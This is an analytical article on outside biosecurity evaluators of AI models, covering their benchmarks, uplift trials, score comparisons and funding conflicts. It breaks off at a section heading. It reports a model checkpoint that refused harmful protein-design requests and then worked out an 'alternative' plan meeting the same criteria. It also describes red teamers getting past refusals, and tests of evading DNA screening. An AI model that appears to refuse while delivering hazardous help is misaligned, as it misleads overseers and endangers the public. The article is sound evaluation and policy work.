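# SecureBio and contracted biosecurity firms as independent assessors of AI models

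## The outside biosecurity evaluators and the jobs AI companies hire them for

Biosecurity evaluators are outside specialists who test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, or who help AI companies run such tests themselves. The main ones are SecureBio, a nonprofit; Deloitte, the consultancy that bought the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific in 2024; and Signature Science, a scientific contractor. The companies that build the most capable models, called developers, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer usually publishes a system card with each new model, which reports the model's abilities and safety test results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of three such reports, argues that publishing them helps build public trust and lets outsiders review the methods.

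Developers run these tests because a model that can explain a laboratory method to a student can also explain it to an attacker. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) points out that doing harm often takes many accurate pieces of information strung together, so a single alarming answer is rarely the worry. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, uses two thresholds. A model crosses CB-1 (for "chemical and biological") if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind.

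Such judgements affect who may use a model. Anthropic explains on its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* that it gives its strongest biology model only to vetted organisations because the same skills could be used for good or harm. The public gets the same underlying model under the name Claude Fable 5.2, with added biology and cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

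A developer's engineers can run a test, but few of them can tell whether an answer about growing a virus is right, or whether it would have saved an attacker time or effort. For its 2023 project, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months red teaming its model with biosecurity experts. They probed the model by hand to find out what harmful help it would give, and learned how to get past its refusals. Anthropic wanted to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests that it could repeat on later models. A benchmark is such a test, with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a scoring rule. Neither red teaming nor a benchmark directly measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. Researchers measure uplift with an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who do not.

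Anthropic also asked for new, impartial third parties to carry out national security evaluations, working between governments and developers. Hardly any such organizations existed in 2023.

### Gryphon Scientific, SecureBio and Signature Science

Gryphon Scientific had advised government and commercial clients on biological risks for about two decades before it began working with AI developers in February 2023. That December, its founder described the work to a US Senate forum in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023). He wrote that Anthropic had approached the firm to red-team its models. (Anthropic's account of its 2023 project doesn't name the experts, but the dates are consistent with Gryphon's involvement.) Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about the gaps in knowledge an attacker would have to fill, from choosing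 an agent to releasing it. They asked the models each question at least ten times because the answers can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. One team member, who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found the models' advice on common problems with that virus to be at postdoctoral level.

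With the developers' help, Gryphon then tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier. These did significantly worse, and Casagrande inferred that the next generation would be less prone to the errors of 2023. If Gryphon had run the same study a year earlier, it would probably have called the risk low.

Casagrande acknowledged that red teaming does not establish whether a model helps an attacker more than a search engine or a library would. Gryphon had helped the RAND Corporation, a research institute, study this by asking teams to plan an attack on paper, some with a model and some with only the internet. The teams with a model planned the operational side significantly better, but there was no significant difference on the scientific side. There were few teams, and Casagrande called the finding preliminary, adding that nobody had yet run a comparison large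 enough to establish how much the models would help.

On April 29, 2024, Deloitte (2024) announced that it had acquired substantially all of Gryphon's assets. Gryphon's scientists, programmers and policy staff joined a consultancy with a large US government practice, and the announcement is much more about federal health work than about AI developers. Deloitte also noted that public accounting rules may prevent it from selling certain services to its "attest" clients, for whom it does audits and similar work. When a later system card credits Deloitte with biosecurity work, the expertise very probably came from Gryphon.

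SecureBio has an AI division and a separate Detection division, which looks for worrying pathogens in genetic sequence data. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the AI team tripled its headcount in 2025. The team's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of expert virology questions, some of which include images. It also has unpublished benchmarks and a set of agentic tests, in which a model works through many steps with software tools instead of answering one question at a time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's tests in their model reports or risk frameworks. SecureBio's income includes grants, licence fees from developers, and government contracts in the United States and the European Union.

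Mueller and Donoughe write that SecureBio also gave developers training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which the developers used to decide what to filter out of their models' training data. SecureBio has therefore contributed to the safeguards of some of the models that developers evaluate with its tests.

Signature Science focuses more on laboratory work. It describes its business in this field as designing experiments on whether AI models help people with biological and chemical laboratory work (Signature Science, 2026). RAND interviewed the company's AI biosafety lead, Danielle LeSassier, as one of 16 practitioners in a study of uplift trials. The practitioners told RAND that the assumptions behind a controlled trial are harder to meet when models change quickly and users' skills vary widely.

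### Four jobs under one name

People use the word "evaluator" for at least four jobs, and outsiders have much more control over the result in some of them than in others.

An evaluator may write a test and hand it over, often under licence, for the developer to run. Anthropic used the Virology Capabilities Test this way for the Claude Mythos Preview system card of April 2026. The developer decides which version of the model to test, with what tools, and what score should cause concern. It can also alter or retire the test. By September 2026 Anthropic had updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to suit the reasoning settings of newer models. It had also announced that it would drop another SecureBio test, on whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening by gene synthesis companies, because it doubted that a good score meant a working virus. Although the scientific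 reasons for both changes were respectable, Anthropic made the decisions.

Contract work is closer to ordinary consulting. The developer designs or commissions a study and pays specialists to red-team the model, write tasks or grade answers. Gryphon did this kind of work for Anthropic in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists another example, an Anthropic uplift trial on acquiring bioweapons that Deloitte graded against a detailed rubric. Even a careful grader may have no say in who took part, how long they had, or what Anthropic concluded from the grades.

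In a pre-release assessment, the evaluator gets access to a model before the public does. From April 2 to April 9, 2026, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints (saved versions from development) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The content filter, a separate system that blocks hazardous biological requests and answers, was off so that SecureBio could see more of what the model could do. SecureBio chose which of its own tests to run, compared GPT-5.5 with other leading models and published a summary under its own name.

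The fourth job is to read the developer's written argument that a risk is acceptable and judge whether the evidence supports it. This doesn't require testing. Anthropic makes the argument mainly in its risk reports, each of which covers all of the company's models at a given date, whereas a system card comes out with each new model. By autumn 2026, SecureBio had published a report on one of these risk reports.

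The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts outside assessments by function. "Supplementation" means lending a developer expertise or staff that it lacks, which the Forum says has less to do with evaluating safety claims. Most contract work and many licensed tests fall into this category. "Robustness" means examining a safety claim by methods the assessor chooses, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5. "Confirmation" means checking the developer's own tests and reasoning, for instance by repeating a test or reviewing a risk report. A developer can therefore name several respected biosecurity organisations in a system card without having asked any of them whether its conclusion is right.

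### Who does what in current system cards

Anthropic gives the most detail. Its Claude Mythos Preview card describes two "long-form virology tasks", developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, in which the model has to design the complex process of acquiring a pathogen from beginning to end. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists long-form virology tasks, co-developed with SecureBio, among the tests for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also had more than a dozen experts red-team the model and several outside graders mark the plans from an uplift trial, but it gives their specialisms and not their names or employers.

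The Claude Mythos 5.1 card, five months later, lists more organisations. Besides the three firms, it includes the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Frontier Design Group, which took part in a planning exercise; and Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company.

| Organisation | Contribution to the Mythos 5.1 tests | Kind of weapon at issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SecureBio | Long-form virology tasks; Virology Capabilities Test; DNA screening evasion test | Known |
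| Deloitte | Long-form virology tasks | Known |
| Signature Science | Long-form virology tasks | Known |
| Center for AI Safety | Virology Capabilities Test, with SecureBio | Known |
| Frontier Design Group | Exercise pairing five PhD-level biologists with specialists in language models | Known and novel |
| Dyno Therapeutics | Two tests of designing or predicting the behaviour of biological sequences | Novel |

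Everything that SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science contributed concerns CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic already assumes as a precaution that its recent models have reached that threshold. In September 2026 the open question was whether the model had reached CB-2. To answer it, Anthropic relied on its red teamers, on the Frontier Design Group exercise (a plan to protect crops from an engineered fungus, with 16 hours to write it) and on Dyno's tests, one of which compares the model with 57 people from the US market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic concluded from this evidence that the model falls short of CB-2, mainly because it produces few novel ideas and makes mistakes that take an expert to catch.

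*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that conclusion as likely but objects to how Anthropic reached it. Only three experts had rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had given outside reviewers a near-final version of the model to assess some other dangers, such as a model acting on its own against its developer's wishes, but disclosed no such review for chemical and biological weapons. The critics found this "highly concerning" given how much depended on the judgement of a few people.

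Anthropic released its next model in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints biology passages from the new model's card. In them, Anthropic reports another exercise for teams of scientists and the graders' estimates of how long the work would have taken without the model. The passages do not identify any outside biosecurity organisation.

OpenAI has used SecureBio for a different job. After testing GPT-5.5, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio thanked OpenAI's Preparedness team, which handles severe risks, for the opportunity. Readers can compare SecureBio's account with OpenAI's.

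Google DeepMind commits to less, as its policy on severe risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1*, provides for outside parties "where required or appropriate". The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) counts chemical and biological weapons among the risks the policy covers, so the policy requires the company to test for them, but the company decides when to bring in an outsider. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 revision, welcomes its stricter security standard but criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

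### Three views of outside assessment

SecureBio regards pre-release testing as a necessary step against biological misuse, and expects the need for third-party assessment to grow as models become more capable. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that without established institutions to decide what to do about a model with dangerous biological abilities, the response could be improvised.

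Developers, speaking through the Frontier Model Forum, say outside assessment can usefully complement their internal safety work in appropriate cases but never replace it. Advocates of auditing think current practice falls short of a real audit because developers can still release a model without having an outsider check their conclusions about biological weapons.

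## What the evaluators' tests have found, and what that says about real risk

The case for outside biosecurity evaluators rests on their results. In April 2025 SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety showed that publicly available models had been outperforming the typical virologist on practical laboratory questions for more than a year. In November 2026 OpenAI fixed a weakness that SecureBio had found in an unreleased model's refusals. It is less clear whether such results mean an attack has become more likely.

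### The Virology Capabilities Test

Much of what virologists know about running experiments is not in textbooks. When an experiment fails, they show a colleague a picture of the cells and ask what to change. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can give the same kind of advice. SecureBio's paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the test was made. Virologists with nearly six years of research experience on average submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. They focus on methods that could be used for medicine or misuse, but SecureBio left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

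According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), each question describes a laboratory situation and offers four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question right about one time in a thousand.

Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 81% of them. The first model to pass the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had released in February 2024.

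An average of 22.1% looks low for experts working in their own field. SecureBio suggests the reason is that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and any single virologist will often differ from that consensus. A model trained on papers, patents and online forums is better at predicting the consensus. The test therefore partly measures agreement with a panel, and "better than 94% of experts" does not mean better at running a virology laboratory. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and began to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

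### What SecureBio found before OpenAI's releases in 2026

The 2025 scores are out of date. SecureBio tested at least four OpenAI models before their release in 2026: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Besides the virology test, it used World-Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about biology that only a few specialists know. The model writes its own answers, and a grader checks each one against a list of points that it must or must not contain.

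| Who took the test | Virology Capabilities Test | World-Class Bio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% | – |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% | – |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release checkpoint (April 2026) | 52.0% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% | about 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 57.8% | 61.6% |

The GPT-5.5 checkpoint outscored every virologist who had taken the virology test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. The checkpoint also beat the experts on two similar tests, one on standard molecular biology and one on a few human pathogens that a panel considered especially worrying. These comparisons can rest on little data, because experts often answer only some of the questions. On World-Class Bio, SecureBio placed the checkpoint above all the experts, although one expert who had answered only two questions scored higher.

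Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes SecureBio's results for that model, which set a record on the virology test but did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on World-Class Bio. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in the latest model and no distinct step up in biological ability.

SecureBio's agentic tests come closer to real work. One asks the model to design DNA fragments, get them past synthesis companies' screening, and write code for a laboratory robot. Another follows nine steps in designing a protein. A third asks the model to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. These tests still take place mostly on a computer, although Cai says in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about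 SecureBio's research, that the team has confirmed some AI-written protocols in a real laboratory.

The screening scores need expert interpretation. A variant of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had stripped of its trained refusals set a record. It reliably found a way past one commercial screening system, but SecureBio noted that the method was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. The refusal-free variant of GPT-6 Astra then produced the first answer to earn full marks on both of SecureBio's criteria. SecureBio's experts doubted that this approach would be efficient or reliable, so its practical value remained uncertain.

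Some of the most useful findings show that counting only refusals would have made the GPT-5.5 checkpoint look safer than it was. In the protein design test, the model first refused every time SecureBio asked for an overall plan with a potentially harmful purpose, but in many of those runs it went on to research an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria for the original one. In the screening task, it refused wholly or partly 23% of the time, but usually gave a partly correct answer anyway.

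SecureBio's staff also talk to the models. Three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours with the GPT-5.5 checkpoints. One of them described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched a still-unpublished follow-up study. It also misread a paper and defended the mistake until the tester pointed it out. The scientists thought the model's tendency to give general advice probably limited its value to a novice. An experienced person might still learn which obstacles to work on and which design tools to use. The scientists didn't systematically try to break the safeguards, and SecureBio said it was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get round them.

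GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on a test of its safeguards. After OpenAI released the model to a limited group, SecureBio gave it high-risk prompts that it should refuse, mixed with harmless ones that it should answer. It answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best models refuse more than 90%, using both trained refusals and content filters.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case of an outside test changing a model. With the content filter off, an early variant rarely refused the screening task, although earlier models had refused it under similar conditions. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public might never have got an answer. But without the update, the content filter would have had to block nearly all requests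 for that task.

### How test conditions move a score

SecureBio's April assessment reports that the GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 53.2% on World-Class Bio. SecureBio's summary of the next assessment reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a GPT-5.5 score of about 59%. OpenAI reports 59.7%. Chance is unlikely to explain the 6.5-point gap between 53.2% and 59.7%, because SecureBio had run the test at least ten times in April and reported a margin of 0.6 points either way.

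Refusals can explain at most part of the gap. The checkpoint refused 4.9% of the questions. If SecureBio marked those as wrong in April and left them out later, the score would rise from 53.2% to about 56% (53.2 divided by 0.951). The software around the model is an unlikely explanation for the rest. SecureBio ran GPT-5.6 Sol inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but Sol scored about 68% with or without Codex, so it would be odd if GPT-5.5 had gained several points from it. The remaining explanations are a difference between the April checkpoint and the version SecureBio tested later, or a change in the grading. Neither SecureBio's summary nor OpenAI's card gives a reason.

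The choice of score affects how fast models appear to be improving. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain over its predecessor is 15 points using the April score and about nine using the later one.

How refusals are scored can decide whether a model passes a threshold. OpenAI still uses a set of 60 unpublished questions, built with Gryphon Scientific, about the practical knowledge an attacker would need. Its threshold is 80%, the score experts get if their most common answer to each question is used. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, which is below the threshold, or 90%, which is above it, if every refusal counts as correct. The difference is equivalent to 16 questions. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper limit, on the grounds that a model may know what it refuses to tell. On OpenAI's own run of the virology test, the same adjustment raises GPT-6 Astra's score from 55.8% to 63.1%.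 SecureBio's score of 57.8% for that model leaves out refused questions. All three virology scores are defensible, but comparing one model's adjusted score with another's unadjusted score can suggest progress that may not exist.

Changing the tasks has a similar effect. In its July card, OpenAI reports that the refusal-free variant of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85% on the test of rebuilding biological AI tools. In its September card, it reports a score of 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol, this time on the six tasks that SecureBio also gave GPT-6 Astra.

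An outside evaluator can reduce this problem by testing every developer's models in the same way. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight companies' practices in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, and observed that outsiders rarely learn how one developer's model does on another developer's test. SecureBio has since opened a public dashboard of its scores that, unlike any single developer's system card, covers nine companies and more than three years of models, with identical settings for each evaluation.

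### The uplift trial that Deloitte graded

Uplift trials address danger more directly than benchmarks do. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes the trial that Deloitte graded. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic recruited participants through two contracting firms and put them in groups of eight to ten. They had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the model-assisted group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Ho and Berg report that the internet-only group scored 25% on average.

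One person can shift the result in groups this small. If one member of an eight-person internet group had scored 80% instead of 20%, the group's average would have risen from 25% to 32.5%, and a measured uplift of, say, 2.5 times would have shrunk to about 1.9. A trial of this size can detect a large effect, but it cannot measure its size precisely, and it could easily miss a modest one.

Ho and Berg had trouble working out what result would have counted as dangerous. Anthropic had set a fivefold uplift as the sign of significant additional risk, but five times 25% is 125%. That might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the rubric that Deloitte used. Some of this secrecy protects hazardous details, but it is hard to see how knowing the maximum score would help an attacker.

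Anthropic admitted it was not sure how uplift on such a test translates into the real world. It applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out the danger. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified, though they did not find the evidence strong.

### From test scores to real danger

Ho and Berg mainly object that the tests are much better at showing safety than danger. A model that does badly on questions about laboratory work probably won't be much help to an attacker, but a good score is "highly ambiguous" because making a weapon involves far more than answering questions. They rate the Virology Capabilities Test well above the other common benchmarks because it covers practical knowledge about working with viruses, but they are sceptical of inferring uplift from any multiple-choice test.

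Sceptics point to two obstacles that such tests hardly measure. An attacker needs manual skill, which people acquire by doing experiments and often cannot put into words, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Ho and Berg think these objections have some force but may be overstated. Virologists don't seem to treat manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than other obstacles, and plenty of people already have access to a laboratory.

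It is also unclear whether a novice could use the help, because a person must know a good deal to ask why a particular experiment failed. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where most people get stuck, and that its questions begin there. This is plausible, but the virology test cannot confirm it. As Cai notes, the test covers only single exchanges, whereas a beginner would need help over weeks and would have to notice when the advice was wrong.

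Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio and its AI team, wrote in February 2026 that it "remains an open question" how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk, and made this a priority for the year.

Two trials from 2026 show how wide the gap between computer tests and laboratory work can be. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology tests on a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They still did worse than the models working alone, so they did not get the full benefit of the models' ability. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices carry out physical laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. They estimated that access to AI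 models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a substantial benefit, no benefit and a slight handicap.

The laboratory trial is the better guide to what a novice could have done in mid-2025, but it is less useful for late 2026 because the models have changed a great deal. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), used a statistical method to separate informative test questions from uninformative ones. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide new information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. Ho and Berg warn that a laboratory trial may overstate the danger by supplying equipment that an attacker would have to find, or understate it by giving participants less time and less reason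 to persist than an attacker.

The concern also extends beyond novices to people who already have skills. OpenAI reports that SecureBio concluded GPT-5.6 Sol could substantially help some of them, such as laboratory experts with little computing experience. Neither of the 2026 trials tested that group.

High scores on existing knowledge don't show that a model can invent a new threat. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw dangerous new ideas out of a refusal-free variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, using short, open-ended prompts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". They found that it struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative. The prompts imitated an attacker without specialist knowledge who was just starting to look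 for ideas, so the results are weaker evidence of what a skilled biologist could get from the same model.

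## Whether evaluators can judge the companies that fund them

SecureBio's experts make judgement calls, such as whether a known way past DNA screening would help an attacker, or whether a refusal followed by half an answer still counts as a refusal. A company about to release a model will prefer some answers to others. OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for the GPT-5.5 assessment, and in August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave another part of SecureBio $17.2 million. The dispute is mainly about whether outsiders could tell if this money had changed a finding.

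### Where SecureBio's money comes from

SecureBio's AI team earns part of its income from the companies whose models it tests, which pay for some assessments and buy licences to run its benchmarks themselves. According to Mueller and Donoughe, the team has also received several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, for work including research on AI agents and operational security. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given the team a multi-year grant. Anthropic employees also donate to SecureBio.

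SecureBio has contracts for similar work with two governments, which gives it customers that don't sell AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation awarded it a contract for biological evaluations. SecureBio then joined a consortium, led by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, that won a three-year contract with the European Commission's AI Office (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio will adapt its existing tests for the Commission, write new ones and measure how human experts do on them.

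Mueller and Donoughe give no amounts, so readers cannot tell from their review how much of its budget the AI team would lose if OpenAI or Anthropic stopped hiring it. Charitable grants are easier to trace, through pages such as Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* and Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory*. The Nucleic Acid Observatory is SecureBio's early-warning programme for pandemics.

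| Funder | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation, August 2026 | Faster detection of outbreaks | $17.2 million |
| Open Philanthropy, November 2024 | General support over three years | $4 million |
| Open Philanthropy, February 2025 | Nucleic Acid Observatory | $3.43 million |
| Open Philanthropy, date not listed | Pathogen early warning | $570,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, March 2025 | Study of how groups of experts do on the Virology Capabilities Test | $37,000 |
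| Open Philanthropy, date not listed | Public dashboard of model scores | $18,550 |

The five Open Philanthropy grants add up to about $8.1 million, less than half of what the OpenAI Foundation gave at once.

### The OpenAI Foundation grant

The grant grew out of a meeting in May 2025 between Jeff Kaufman, who leads SecureBio's Detection division, and Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI. Shavit was thinking about how to prepare for models that could seriously help someone cause a pandemic. When Kaufman shared notes from the meeting, his colleagues mostly replied that OpenAI might start by not making such models. Kaufman thought this was fair in many ways, but other companies were also advancing quickly, so the world would need better defences even if OpenAI stopped.

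Shavit introduced him to Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Both men later moved to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose endowment is a stake of about 25% in OpenAI. The foundation put Zaremba in charge of its AI resilience programme, which includes biosecurity.

The Detection team sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without choosing in advance which pathogens to look for, so it could detect an engineered virus that is on nobody's list. SecureBio plans to use the grant over the next year to cut the time between sample and usable result from fourteen days to three. It will also collect swabs in three more cities and hire outside consultants to look for ways an attacker could escape detection.

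Although none of this involves testing AI models, the concern is that the AI team might assess OpenAI too leniently to improve Detection's chances of another grant. Kaufman acknowledges that the OpenAI Foundation and the company are closely linked. Their boards were almost identical when he wrote about the grant in August, though the Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board. The Foundation's endowment consists of OpenAI shares, so a biosecurity finding that seriously damaged the company would also leave the Foundation with less to give away.

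SecureBio's main safeguard is to keep the divisions apart, with separate leaders, budgets and deliverables. The Foundation restricted the grant to Detection, which keeps the money in its own account, and attached no conditions on what anyone at SecureBio may research or publish. Nobody in Detection reviews the AI team's reports before they come out. Kaufman and the head of the AI team have agreed that the team should not consider Detection's funding prospects. According to Kaufman, Shavit wanted to check that SecureBio's policies were strong enough.

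Separate accounts stop the grant from paying for model evaluations, but SecureBio's staff may still want their colleagues' work in the other division to continue. In 2025 the AI team helped the Nucleic Acid Observatory build a tool that picks out suspicious genetic sequences for experts to examine, and Mueller and Donoughe want more such joint work. As SecureBio's executive director, Mueller also has reason to care about both divisions' finances.

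Kaufman's best evidence comes from April 2026, when the AI team was assessing GPT-5.5. The grant was at what he considers its most sensitive stage, because the signs were very positive but the Foundation had not decided. The AI team's leaders knew about the pending grant but still published their concerns, including the finding that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous request and then largely fulfilled it.

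This is real evidence, because a team determined to please OpenAI could have left the finding out. But it is only one case, and the report was milder than Kaufman's later account. Kaufman calls the safeguards on those benchmarks illusory, while in its report's opening summary SecureBio described the refusals in its experts' conversations with the model as "relatively robust" and warned that rewording a prompt could weaken them. The finding about false refusals comes later, in the detailed results. There may be a good scientific reason for this, since the conversations and the benchmarks tested different things. But it shows how hard leniency would be to detect, because it could change a report's emphasis without removing any facts.

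Kaufman worries less about someone at OpenAI demanding a favourable report than about SecureBio gradually becoming more generous without anyone asking. He has promised to speak out, and if necessary resign, if anyone uses Detection's funding to put pressure on the AI team. That might deter open pressure, but a gradual change would give him no obvious moment to act. He has asked readers to point out anything from SecureBio that seems unfairly kind to OpenAI or Anthropic.

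### The argument over accepting the money

One critic told Kaufman publicly that disclosing a conflict of interest does nothing to remove it. The critic considered OpenAI reckless, citing its handling of an incident in which its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The critic feared that the grant would give the company licence to develop more dangerous biological abilities, and thought Kaufman's offer to resign didn't help, because someone with fewer qualms would replace him.

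Kaufman agreed that OpenAI had been reckless, but he did not see how the grant would make it more so, since commercial pressure and the race with other companies already push it to move as fast as possible. He called the grant a rounding error compared with those forces. He said his largest worry about the grant was that OpenAI might point to the Foundation's generosity when people demanded costlier precautions. A better warning system would not make up for weaker safeguards, because it would detect some attacks earlier without preventing them.

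The critic also argued that a grant lasting several years would have been a better sign of independence, because SecureBio would not need to please the Foundation again soon. Kaufman replied that SecureBio had asked for only one year of funding, and conceded that this might have been a mistake. The grant's length is the critic's strongest point, because a funder has the most influence shortly before a renewal, and SecureBio will have to look for more money while its AI team is still testing OpenAI's models.

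When asked whether SecureBio could have managed without the grant, Kaufman estimated that refusing OpenAI-linked money would have delayed Detection's work by about six months. Refusing all money linked to AI companies would have been much harder, he thought. He would count donations from Anthropic employees as linked, and probably Coefficient Giving's grants too. Without any of this money, Detection would probably have had to shrink substantially or do work it considered less valuable.

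The critic asked whether the AI team had freely said that it felt able to criticise OpenAI, or had merely stayed silent. Kaufman answered that the team had repeatedly encouraged him to take the grant and did not expect it to affect their work. He said he was not the right person to discuss how comfortable any evaluator currently feels criticising AI companies. His answer supports the claim that the grant did not make the team feel less free to criticise OpenAI, but it does not show how free the team felt before the grant.

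### Repeat business

Kaufman himself says that payments for assessments are a closer tie than the grant. A developer typically pays when SecureBio evaluates its models, and the money goes to the team that writes the report, with no separate division in between.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) compare evaluators funded by the companies they assess with financial auditors. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. They add that research on auditors has found that such incentives bias findings in management's favour even where there is no fraud.

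SecureBio's published rules bar it from accepting payment that depends on its results and from giving any developer organisational or financial control over its research. When it charges for an assessment, it asks for enough to cover its costs, and it does some assessments for free. These rules prevent a developer from withholding a fee because it dislikes a report, but not from hiring a different assessor next time.

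Kaufman is much more worried about access than about payment. Developers decide who may test an unreleased model and on what terms, so evaluators have an incentive to speak of them in ways that will get them invited back, even if they work for free. He thinks the best remedy is for governments to require developers to give evaluators access, and to set rules on which payments and gifts evaluators may accept. He believes such rules would still allow the OpenAI Foundation grant.

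Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, has a different policy. It asks developers to pay a fair market price, but *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out other grants or investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Apollo also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off evaluations of that company. The rule on grants might not technically cover one from the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally distinct from the company. But the rule seems meant to stop an evaluator from depending on a developer for anything beyond the agreed fee, and the Foundation's grant creates some dependence of that kind.

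SecureBio also promises to disclose its funding, or the lack of it, in all public-facing reports, which is the easiest of its rules for an outsider to check. SecureBio did not disclose in its GPT-5.5 report that OpenAI had paid. Kaufman mentioned it four months later when he wrote about the grant. The omission did not break the promise, because SecureBio published the report before its rules, but it cites the report in those rules as an example of its independent publishing.

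In its public summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, SecureBio did not say who paid for the work. The summary links to a separate technical report, and naming the funder there would satisfy the rule. But many people read only the summary, where one sentence would be enough to inform them.

### Testing safeguards it helped to build

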